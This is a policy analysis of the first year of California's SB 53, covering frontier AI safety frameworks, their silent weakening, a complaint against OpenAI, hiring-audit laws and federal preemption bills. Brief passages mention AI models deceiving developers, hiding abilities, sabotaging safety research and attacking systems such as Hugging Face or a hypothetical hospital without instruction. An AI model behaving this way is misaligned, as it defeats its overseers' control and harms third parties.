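By the time SB 53 took effect in January 2026, many developers had already published safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve such companies by December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The first policy had appeared in September 2023. On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply with the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The plan covered cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, loss of control, and how the company would respond to a safety incident.

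The best outside assessment of these documents is probably the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven reviewers graded nine companies on evidence available by early June. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The reviewers were not impressed, and for safety frameworks they gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D.

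Their main complaints were that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules on who makes decisions. OpenAI's leaders could override its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear who could stop a release without the executives' agreement. xAI had no procedure linking a breach of its risk thresholds to a release decision. The reviewers are not neutral, since the institute campaigns on catastrophic risk and one of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which sponsored SB 53. But anyone can check these complaints against the frameworks. Most of the faults are probably legal, because SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach without requiring the approach to be good.

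Developers can meet the law's other main publication duty, the transparency report, with the system cards they were already writing. OpenAI, for example, relied on the system card for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex when a watchdog accused it of breaking the law. It is therefore hard to identify anything in these cards that exists only because of SB 53. At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", Mission Local reported.

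### Whether companies promised less

A company that can face a penalty for breaking its framework has a reason to promise less in it. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks and compared 710 commitments across successive versions. For each important change, Zhu recorded whether the commitment became stronger or weaker, and whether a reader could learn this from the company's own account of the revision. The table shows the main revisions that Zhu traced after SB 53 took effect.

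| Developer | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | New | Changes not fully identified in the company's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| Naver | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |
| xAI | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account published |

Across all revisions, before and after the law, 75% of the important changes to existing commitments weakened them, but that excludes 173 new commitments. Counting those, slightly under half of all changes were for the worse. The share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them was 78% in revisions before January 2026 and 72% in later ones. There is therefore no sign that the threat of penalties made companies weaken their commitments faster, and little sign that it stopped them from doing so.

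Google DeepMind, for example, weakened one of its commitments. One of its thresholds covered models that could substantially speed up AI research, "e.g. 2x" compared with 2020–2024. The next version compared progress with "historical rates" and gave no number, though the company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Without a number, outsiders would struggle to test the commitment against data, which they could have done with the earlier version.

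Meta is the company most likely to have improved because of SB 53. Its 2026 revision added 57 commitments, and the Future of Life Institute moved it from sixth place to fourth in its overall ranking. Meta had been less open the year before, when it released Llama 4 without a technical report and declined to sign the European code of practice. The California law is a plausible reason for the change, but Meta also had to prepare for the EU's AI Act and may have had reasons of its own.

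xAI's record is worse. Zhu found 44 important changes between its December 2025 and June 2026 versions and no published explanation of any of them. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a justification within 30 days of a material modification to its framework. Zhu doesn't accuse xAI of breaking the law, and the study counts changes to single commitments, while the law refers to the framework as a whole. But it would be difficult to argue that 44 changes, 24 of which weakened something, were immaterial. If xAI gave no justification elsewhere, this may be a simpler case for the Attorney General than the better-known complaint against OpenAI.

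Even when a company explains a revision, readers may not be able to tell what changed. In the eight revisions that came with an explanation, readers could not fully identify 64% of the important changes. For about half of those, the explanation mentioned the general type of commitment but not what had happened to it. Companies left 70% of weakened commitments unclear, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. Zhu therefore proposes that developers list every material change and its direction. Anthropic has marked up the full text for five of the seven revisions to its main safety policy, but not for the largest one.

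Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance framework for its legal duties. It moved some of its promises about security audits there from its main policy, which may have made them easier to enforce. But the company has withdrawn three earlier versions of the framework from its website, so readers can see the list of changes but can't check it against them.

These figures are best treated as approximate, because Claude models did the first round of coding and the later checks, and no human apart from Zhu coded the changes independently. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study, though its results are poor enough that favouritism seems unlikely. The models mostly agreed on which changes were important and in which direction they went, but agreed less on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part.

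### The complaint against OpenAI

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. After OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the company had broken its own safety framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) presents both sides. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, has also criticised Anthropic's training data summary.

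OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards for models with "high" cybersecurity risk, in case they deceive people, sabotage safety research or hide their abilities. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* states that this was the first release the company treated as high-risk in this area, and that it was "activating the associated safeguards". OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. According to the Midas Project, the company did not appear to have put the safeguards against misaligned behaviour in place before the release.

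OpenAI replied that it had complied. In the system card, it explained that these safeguards were needed only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. The company conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had only indirect tests, and no definitive measure, of long-range autonomy.

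The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the world on tests of autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified its rules before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode thought the text was unambiguous. The newsletter modelrepublic reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. OpenAI's reading may be what its staff had always intended, but because it revealed that intention in the same document that announced the release, readers largely have to take its word for it.

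California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, would decide whether to bring a case. His office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No finding or penalty appears to have followed. The law protects statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This might help OpenAI against a charge of misleading the public, but it would not obviously excuse a failure to follow the framework itself.

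The law worked for the early steps of the action cycle, but the cycle seems to have stalled at OpenAI's response. OpenAI published its framework and its system card, and expert readers compared the two and found what they considered a contradiction. SB 53 let them allege a breach of the law rather than just a broken promise. Zhu's collection, which runs into the summer of 2026, contains no newly numbered version of OpenAI's framework after the dispute, though the company may have clarified the text without renumbering it. As modelrepublic notes, no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model is released.

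### Enforcement and the Carnegie report

In February 2026, Bonta told Reuters that he was building an AI accountability programme. His office had already sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter over sexual images that Grok had made of people without their consent (Reuters, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). The letter concerns a present harm outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Bonta later announced an investigation into the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. State officials did not consider that attack reportable under SB 53.

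Other states relied on older laws as well. Fifteen attorneys general, led by Brenna Bird of Iowa, ordered OpenAI in August to preserve its records of the attack, according to MLex (2026). They wrote that facts "already in the public record" suggested possible violations of consumer protection and data privacy law. Public information can therefore lead to enforcement even if the disclosure law carries small fines. But OpenAI had announced the attack even though SB 53 did not appear to require it.

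*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and others, is a guide to implementing SB 53. It identifies early choices that will shape how well the law works, including which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how to sort incident reports by urgency.

California will have nothing to check if it accepts frameworks as vague as Larkfield's promise to "take appropriate measures", but if it insists on detail, a company may commit itself to tests that become useless within months. A broad definition of an incident would have covered the break-ins of 2026, but it might also bring in many trivial reports, and the Office of Emergency Services would have to find the serious ones. The Carnegie paper concludes that California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

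That will require experts, and the state has to compete for them with the companies it oversees. California hired Michael Chen, but two others who worked on the Carnegie report have gone to AI companies. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar went to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of the report's advisers, went to OpenAI.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which covers hiring software, has a longer record than SB 53 and deals with a harm that people already suffer. The city enacted it in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), an employer may not use an automated hiring tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, the results are public and applicants have received notice. An independent auditor must calculate an "impact ratio", the selection rate for one race or gender divided by the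 rate for the group with the highest rate.

Suppose the applicants with foreign-sounding names all belong to one ethnic group. The stricter of the two employers that use Larkfield's biased model then has a ratio of 0.70 (14% against 20%), and the other has about 0.93 (74% against 80%). The city's rules sometimes allow an audit to use data from other employers that have the same tool. If the two employers have equal numbers of applicants and an auditor combines their data, the ratio is 0.88 (44% against 50%). The stricter employer could then publish a figure above the usual four-fifths standard, even though its own ratio is below it.

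Very few employers published anything. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of nineteen audits in the law's first six months. In a more systematic search for *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant might, for the documents the law requires. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices to applicants from 13.

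This does not mean that 95% of the employers broke the law, because Local Law 144 covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does so only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. A company whose software scores every applicant can decide that its recruiters give equal weight to experience and that the law therefore does not apply. It can then publish nothing, and nobody outside the company can see how the recruiters use the score.

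Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because a missing audit may mean either that an employer broke the law or that the law did not apply. The 18 published audits would mean 90% compliance if 20 of the 391 employers used covered tools, but only 6% if 300 did. No one, including Wright and colleagues, can tell from the employers' websites alone which figure is closer to the truth.

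Discretion probably also affected which results became public. Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a bad ratio had a strong reason to decide that the law did not cover it, since a rejected applicant's lawyer could use a published figure of 0.70. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* describes a similar incentive under AB 2013, where a developer may prefer the small risk of a penalty for not disclosing to the risk of a copyright or privacy claim if it does.

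Frontier developers can less easily deny that SB 53 covers them, because there are only a few and journalists know roughly which companies earn more than $500 million and train the largest models. But once covered, developers have similar discretion. A developer decides whether a model has reached one of its own thresholds, as OpenAI did with long-range autonomy, and is the first to judge whether an incident qualifies for a report. If California's first annual summary contains no incidents, outsiders will not know whether nothing happened, the definition was too narrow or companies did not report what happened.

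Local Law 144 would be more useful if it required every employer with scoring software to publish whether it thinks the law covers that software, and why. An applicant could then challenge the explanation. New York State will impose part of this requirement on frontier AI from 2027, when large developers will have to file a statement with its new office.

### Paperwork or evidence

Some critics think SB 53 gives the public little more than paperwork. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) finds that the law meets a set of AI policy principles only partly or vaguely. According to the analysis, controlling catastrophic risk requires demonstrated abilities, verified compliance and institutions to support them, whereas SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions". This is slightly unfair, since large developers must also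 summarise the results of their risk assessments, but the law does not provide for anyone to verify those results.

The most important evidence so far has come from outside the disclosure documents, though supporters can reply that the documents also create evidence. The public learned about the break-ins of 2026 from companies' voluntary announcements, and outside investigators saw only what the companies allowed. Mission Local reported that OpenAI limited METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to 18 days of activity and got them to agree not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. The confidential filings that California receives may be more useful, but outsiders cannot tell.

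The stronger reply is that SB 53 turns promises into legal duties, so an engineer who reports a skipped test has better protection and a watchdog can ask the Attorney General to act. These are gains even if they have not yet led to a penalty. They matter most when the promises are precise, which makes the weakening Zhu found more troubling.

Evidence from SB 53's first year mostly supports the criticism that the law produces paperwork rather than changes in conduct. Meta's longer framework is the clearest candidate for an improvement, but nobody has shown that any company delayed a release or added a safeguard because of the law. Newsom's administration also seems to have lost some confidence in rules that companies write for themselves. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations that the state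 set baseline standards itself and require independent testing.

One year is a short trial, however, and a single enforcement decision could make the law considerably more effective. If Bonta's office published its reasons for accepting or rejecting OpenAI's interpretation, other developers would learn how much ambiguity they could safely leave in their frameworks. Investigating the complaint and then dropping it without explanation would leave companies without guidance and give watchdogs less reason to read the next system card closely.

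## Where the agreement ends: binding standards, liability and federal preemption

Few advocates in either group think disclosure is enough. In November 2025, within about two months of Newsom signing SB 53, a group close to the safety-focused side argued that Congress should not copy it. On the harms-focused side, legal scholars object that disclosure rules leave out the more basic question of whether some AI systems should exist at all. By September 2026, organisations from both groups were jointly asking the Senate for binding rules.

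### Four gaps in SB 53

In the November memo, *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, Americans for Responsible Innovation called California's law a good first step but said it lacks verification, minimum standards, a way to keep up with the technology, and emergency powers. The group quoted Newsom, who had said the bill "does a little, not enough."

SB 53 requires companies to keep their promises but doesn't assign anyone to check whether they do. The state has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, so the group expected enforcement only in flagrant cases, and nothing in the law's first year contradicts that expectation.

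SB 53 also doesn't require the promises to be adequate. A company could announce that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risk because it thinks the risk unimportant, and it could drop an inconvenient promise by publishing a new policy. If Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, discovered that its released model could take over a hospital network, the law would not require the company to act. The group's example of a better law was New York's RAISE Act, which at that point still banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models. Governor Hochul negotiated the ban away a month later.

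The point about keeping up is the most useful one for Congress. California passes hundreds of bills a year and can easily amend SB 53, whereas Congress can take years to change a law even when most people agree it should. A federal law would therefore need an agency that can adjust which developers it covers and what they must report. After the break-ins of summer 2026, for example, California's legislators can widen their definition of a reportable incident next year, but a federal copy of SB 53 might have kept the narrow one for a decade.

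The last gap is that SB 53 gives officials no emergency powers. If they learned from a confidential filing that a catastrophe was about to happen, the law would give them no authority to stop it.

The best reply is that nobody yet knows how to do some of what the memo demands. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this objection to OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework. It argues that the blueprint's most important parts, including evaluations of severe risks and third-party audits, rely on methods that do not exist yet. If no test can reliably show whether Larkfield's model would help an amateur make a virus, any legal limit on that ability will be somewhat arbitrary. On this view, disclosure should come first because it helps researchers develop better tests.

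This is a good reason to delay some standards but not all of them. An auditor doesn't need new science to check whether Larkfield ran the hospital test it had promised, and Illinois will require roughly this kind of check from 2028. Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted an agency to develop standards over time, starting from the industry's best practices, rather than have Congress write test scores into a statute. The objection hardly affects emergency powers, since officials can sometimes recognise a disaster without a validated benchmark.

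### Half measures

In *Against AI Half Measures*, Hartzog, Richards and colleagues argue that four popular remedies are worthwhile but too weak alone: transparency, reducing bias, adopting ethical principles and giving people control over their own data. Some of their objections to transparency come from the scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who pointed out that exposure changes nothing if the people in charge do not fear it, and that a company can bury a damaging fact under many harmless ones.

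Hartzog and colleagues' more distinctive argument is that legislators take the use of AI systems for granted. A rule on how to document hiring software, for example, assumes that employers will use it. They call this the "Inevitability Narrative" and want lawmakers to remember that people choose to build these systems and can also choose to prohibit them.

Suppose Larkfield removes the three-point penalty its model gives applicants with foreign-sounding names, and publishes convincing evidence that the scores are now fair. Under most disclosure laws, this would be a success. Hartzog and colleagues would still worry. They think a more accurate system can be more dangerous because it is more attractive to powerful people, who can abuse it. An employer that trusts the scores might stop interviewing people, or start using the same model to monitor its staff. They therefore want duties of loyalty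 and care, rules on design, a right for individuals to sue, and outright bans on the most dangerous systems.

They answer much of their own objection. They accept that trustworthy AI requires transparency, and call it a "foundational and stackable" half measure, meaning that legislators can build on it. They cite AB 2013, California's training data law, as an example of a disclosure bill. They list AB 2930, the failed bill on discriminatory AI, among proposals that combine disclosure with other duties and so lay the groundwork for something better. A legislature that passes a disclosure law can still ban a system later, and the disclosures may provide the evidence for a ban. Bans also suit particular uses better than general-purpose models. For example, a state could ban employers from scoring applicants by their facial expressions without banning Larkfield's model, which also translates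 letters and writes software.

Hartzog and colleagues could still answer that half measures make it seem that lawmakers have done enough. California offers mixed evidence. A year after Newsom signed SB 53, his administration was recommending baseline standards and independent testing for frontier models, so disclosure evidently hadn't satisfied everyone. But the state still has no general law on automated decisions about jobs and housing comparable to the proposal legislators shelved in 2025.

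Some people worried about advanced AI also want to ban systems outright. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to prohibit superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). But his ban would apply to something companies hope to build, while Hartzog and colleagues also have in mind software that employers, landlords and police already use.

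### The letter to the Senate

On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill that week. The two had already proposed a federal testing programme in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, so that Congress could base regulation on evidence. John Kennedy planned to introduce his "kill switch" bill on the day of the letter. Stanciuc found no timetable for a vote on any of the Senate's AI bills.

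The letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published, makes three demands:

- The government, and not AI companies, should set binding and enforceable safety standards for advanced AI.
- Independent evaluators should examine advanced models, including before companies use them internally, and these audits should be mandatory.
- Federal law should be a floor that states can build on, and Congress should not replace strong state laws with weaker federal standards.

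The signatories called this the minimum they would expect. They acknowledged that companies had made progress on voluntary transparency, but wrote that it would "continue to fall short if it is not paired with binding federal standards." Two of the demands repeat the November memo's points about standards and verification. The signatories did not ask for emergency powers or an agency that could update the rules.

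Most of the letter is about catastrophe. The signatories attributed their alarm to that summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts, and wrote that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". Present harms get much less space. The signatories accused companies in one sentence of releasing products that endanger users, and in another mentioned child safety rules for chatbots as deserving attention beyond the minimum. They did not mention discrimination, jobs, privacy or creative work.

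The signatures of Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports and Public Citizen are therefore striking. Child-safety groups had hardly mentioned catastrophe when they urged Newsom to sign SB 53, but a year later some harms-focused groups endorsed the safety-focused argument. They may have become more worried about catastrophe after the break-ins, and they may also have seen little downside to signing, since they too want Congress to stop companies from writing their own rules.

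### Who stayed and who left

The table compares the letter's signatories with SB 53's registered supporters, sorted by main cause. A few placements are debatable.

| Main cause | SB 53, September 2025 | Senate letter, September 2026 | Examples from the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of advanced AI | 15 | 7 | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, FAR.AI |
| Children, young people and families | 13 | 3 | Common Sense Media, Institute for Family Studies |
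| Privacy, consumers and accountability of technology companies | 8 | 5 | Consumer Reports, Public Citizen |
| Companies and investors | 7 | 0 | |
| Labour | 3 | 0 | |
| Other or mixed | 8 | 5 | Encode, Common Cause |
| Total | 54 | 20 | |

The groups that ran the campaign for SB 53 remained allies. Two of the bill's three sponsors, Encode and the Secure AI Project, signed the letter, as did Economic Security Project Action, the national counterpart of the third. Design It For Us, which had helped write the child-safety groups' letter to Newsom, signed too. The Future of Life Institute and Common Sense Media had also supported SB 53.

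Companies dropped out completely. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, but it could hardly have signed a letter saying that AI laboratories "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety." Anthropic's own proposed federal law, which news outlets described a month later, was quite different.

No union signed either. Unions were probably still interested in federal AI law, since labour groups were among the opponents of a House draft in June, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). A letter about rogue models that did not mention jobs may have had little to offer their members. Creators' groups also did not sign, nor did the rights and AI ethics organisations that had not registered support for SB 53, such as the American Civil Liberties Union and DAIR.

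The fall from 54 to 20 overstates the loss of support. Many of SB 53's supporters were Californian organisations with no particular reason to write to the Senate, and a campaign has months to collect names for a bill but perhaps only days for a letter. The safety-focused share rose only from 28% to 35%. The balance was less even among the five individuals, four of whom work on advanced AI, including Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. The fifth was Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act.

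Part of the alliance also supported a harder demand, mainly its organisers and the national groups that monitor technology companies. The companies' reason for not supporting it is obvious, but the unions' reason is less certain.

### The preemption bargain

In return for accepting national rules, much of the industry wants preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. Companies would agree to publish safety frameworks and report incidents to the federal government, and they would no longer have to follow the laws of California, New York and Illinois, or any that other states might add. Advocates would get rules that apply nationwide, including in states that would never have passed their own.

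Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat who would support such a bargain, according to the Institute for Law & AI. He persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her. The two made their case in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and on 4 June 2026 they released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

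The draft's disclosure rules were stricter than state law in some respects. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* notes that it allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. If Larkfield published its safety framework 30 days late, it could have faced a fine of $30 million, compared with $1 million in California. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the deaths or damage in a catastrophe could come from more than one incident, and that an incident could be reportable without causing actual harm. Larkfield would probably have had to report the theft of its model's weights even if no one had used them yet. But the draft exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or less, and its reportable incidents did not include a model deceiving its developer, the only kind of incident in SB 53 that the break-ins of summer 2026 might have matched.

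Groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed it, the Washington Examiner reported, and a safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

In July, Trahan and Obernolte introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes it as "a visibility bill at heart" with strong enforcement. Any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to provide transparency and incident reports. Those with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to register, publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. The bill would override state law on three specific subjects, not on all AI development, and states could still regulate how people use AI. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Obernolte's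 office, Representative Scott Peters praised the bill for replacing a fifty-state patchwork with uniform standards.

The sponsors had narrowed the preemption but also made it permanent. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected in the group's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that state laws would lose their force immediately, while the federal system of private auditors would take years to set up. Suppose Congress had passed the bill at the end of 2026 and the first federal audits had taken place in 2030. If the preemption clause covered audits, those that Illinois requires from January 2028 would never have begun, and Larkfield would have gone two years without an audit that state law now guarantees. Carson also feared that loose drafting might override laws that protect patients and consumers. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026)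 also reversed one of the draft's improvements by again requiring that a catastrophe arise from a single incident.

The two groups resist preemption for different reasons. Safety-focused advocates fear that Congress will pass a weak law and then be unable to amend it as models improve. Harms-focused advocates have won most of their victories in states and cities, such as California's rules on companion chatbots and New York City's required audits of hiring software, and a broad preemption clause could undo them.

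A negotiator could exploit this difference. Congress could override only the laws on frontier models, in which case harms-focused groups would lose very little, or it could offer strict frontier standards in return for overriding everything else, which might tempt some safety-focused groups. The signatories of the September letter publicly rejected both approaches by insisting on a floor. This gave each group some protection against having its priorities traded away, which may matter more to them than any particular disclosure rule.

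The bargain had broken down by December, at least for the time being. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act does not preempt stronger state laws, and that Obernolte is not formally on the new bill. This suggests he may have made preemption a condition of his support, though Trahan has said that the two are still talking.

### Where the federal proposals stop

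Some pending federal bills, such as the four senators' AI Systems Transparency Act, provide only for disclosure or monitoring. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to track how well AI systems can develop their successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The main proposals on frontier models go further, to varying degrees.

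| Proposal | Duties beyond disclosure | Government power over release | Stronger state laws | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Independent audits | Can halt a deployment | Overrides some | Introduced, since revised |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent evaluations, but no binding federal standards | Can block dangerous models | Remain | Not law; no formal Republican co-lead |
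| MONITOR Act | Independent evaluations | Must approve each advanced model first | Remain | Announced by Senator Adam Schiff on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government standards, tests by government staff, liability | Can block dangerous models | Remain | Discussion draft, published 2 December |
| Anthropic's draft | Obeying orders to stop a model | Commerce Department only, against imminent, catastrophic risk | States could not stop a model | Draft, reported in October |

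The revised FRONTIER Act stays closest to disclosure. The government could block a dangerous model, but without binding standards, Larkfield might not know in advance what counted as too dangerous.

Only the SAFE AI Act clearly meets all three of the letter's demands. Sara Jacobs, one of its Democratic sponsors, called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, wanted room for Utah and other states to write their own safeguards. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. According to Hashim and colleagues, CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models improve and require human oversight of AI research, which would in effect let it forbid fully automated research. Apart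 from emergency orders, most of the bill's provisions would start 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in March 2027, most of them would not apply to Larkfield until September 2028.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* reported that the company's draft would let the government act against a model only if the risk was imminent and catastrophic, with a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Critics accused Anthropic of deciding how many deaths were acceptable, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). That is a little unfair, because SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act use almost the same numbers. But in SB 53 the numbers determine which risks a company has to write about, while in Anthropic's draft they limit when anyone can stop a model. According to Tom's Hardware, the draft would also make the Commerce Department in effect the only agency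 that could stop a model, which is hard to reconcile with the September letter's demand that states keep the right to add their own rules.

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again. Democrats will then control Congress, which should help Trahan and Schiff, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

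The Trump administration may act before Congress does. In June, Trump signed an order asking developers to voluntarily submit frontier models for a 30-day review. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect turn the administration's current approach into law. They also report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Independent audits might therefore become normal before Congress votes on them, although a future president could drop an executive policy much more easily than a statute.

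### Liability and approval before release

The September signatories asked for neither liability nor licensing, which probably made the letter easier to sign.

Both groups support some form of liability, but for different purposes. Hartzog and colleagues want individuals to be able to sue, and think a compliance checklist cannot replace liability when AI harms the public. Safety-focused groups backed SB 1047, which included liability provisions, but lawsuits are a poor defence against the largest disasters. If Larkfield were worth $20 billion and its model caused $100 billion in damage, the company could pay for at most a fifth of it, and money could not compensate anyone who was killed. Safety-focused groups therefore have more reason to put standards and testing first.

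The new liability proposals may help hacked companies more than the people represented by groups focused on present harms. Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reported that senators from both parties have pushed for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, partly to give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents.

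A hospital that Larkfield's model attacked without being told to would be an ideal plaintiff under rules like these. A teenager whom the chatbot encouraged to hurt himself might not be, because he was using the product and so may not count as a third party. The rejected job applicant is a third party, but Larkfield could argue that the model ranked applicants as the employer asked. Much depends on how the final texts define these terms, so groups focused on present harms have good reason to read the definitions closely before endorsing a liability bill.

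Requiring approval before release divides the groups more deeply. The MONITOR Act would give safety-focused advocates something close to the licensing that the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice requested in 2023. Harms-focused advocates who worry about market power may fear that the largest companies would capture the licensing agency. Even an independent agency might approve Larkfield's model because the model could not help anyone make a weapon. Employers might then treat the approval as a sign that the model was fit to rank job applicants.

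Congress could also tell the agency to test for discrimination. But Hartzog and colleagues point out that fairness has competing definitions, and that choosing one is a political decision. An agency that had to make that choice before each release would be slow, and companies would probably sue over every refusal. Bans on particular uses avoid this problem, which is one reason to expect harms-focused groups to keep asking for them.

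The SAFE AI Act's approach might be easier for both groups to accept, because developers would have to meet government standards but not get a licence for each model. The Act would help harms-focused groups only if the Commerce Department wrote standards on the dangers they care about. Jacobs has presented the bill as protection for public safety, critical infrastructure and national security, so rules on chatbots for children or on hiring would probably still have to come from the states.
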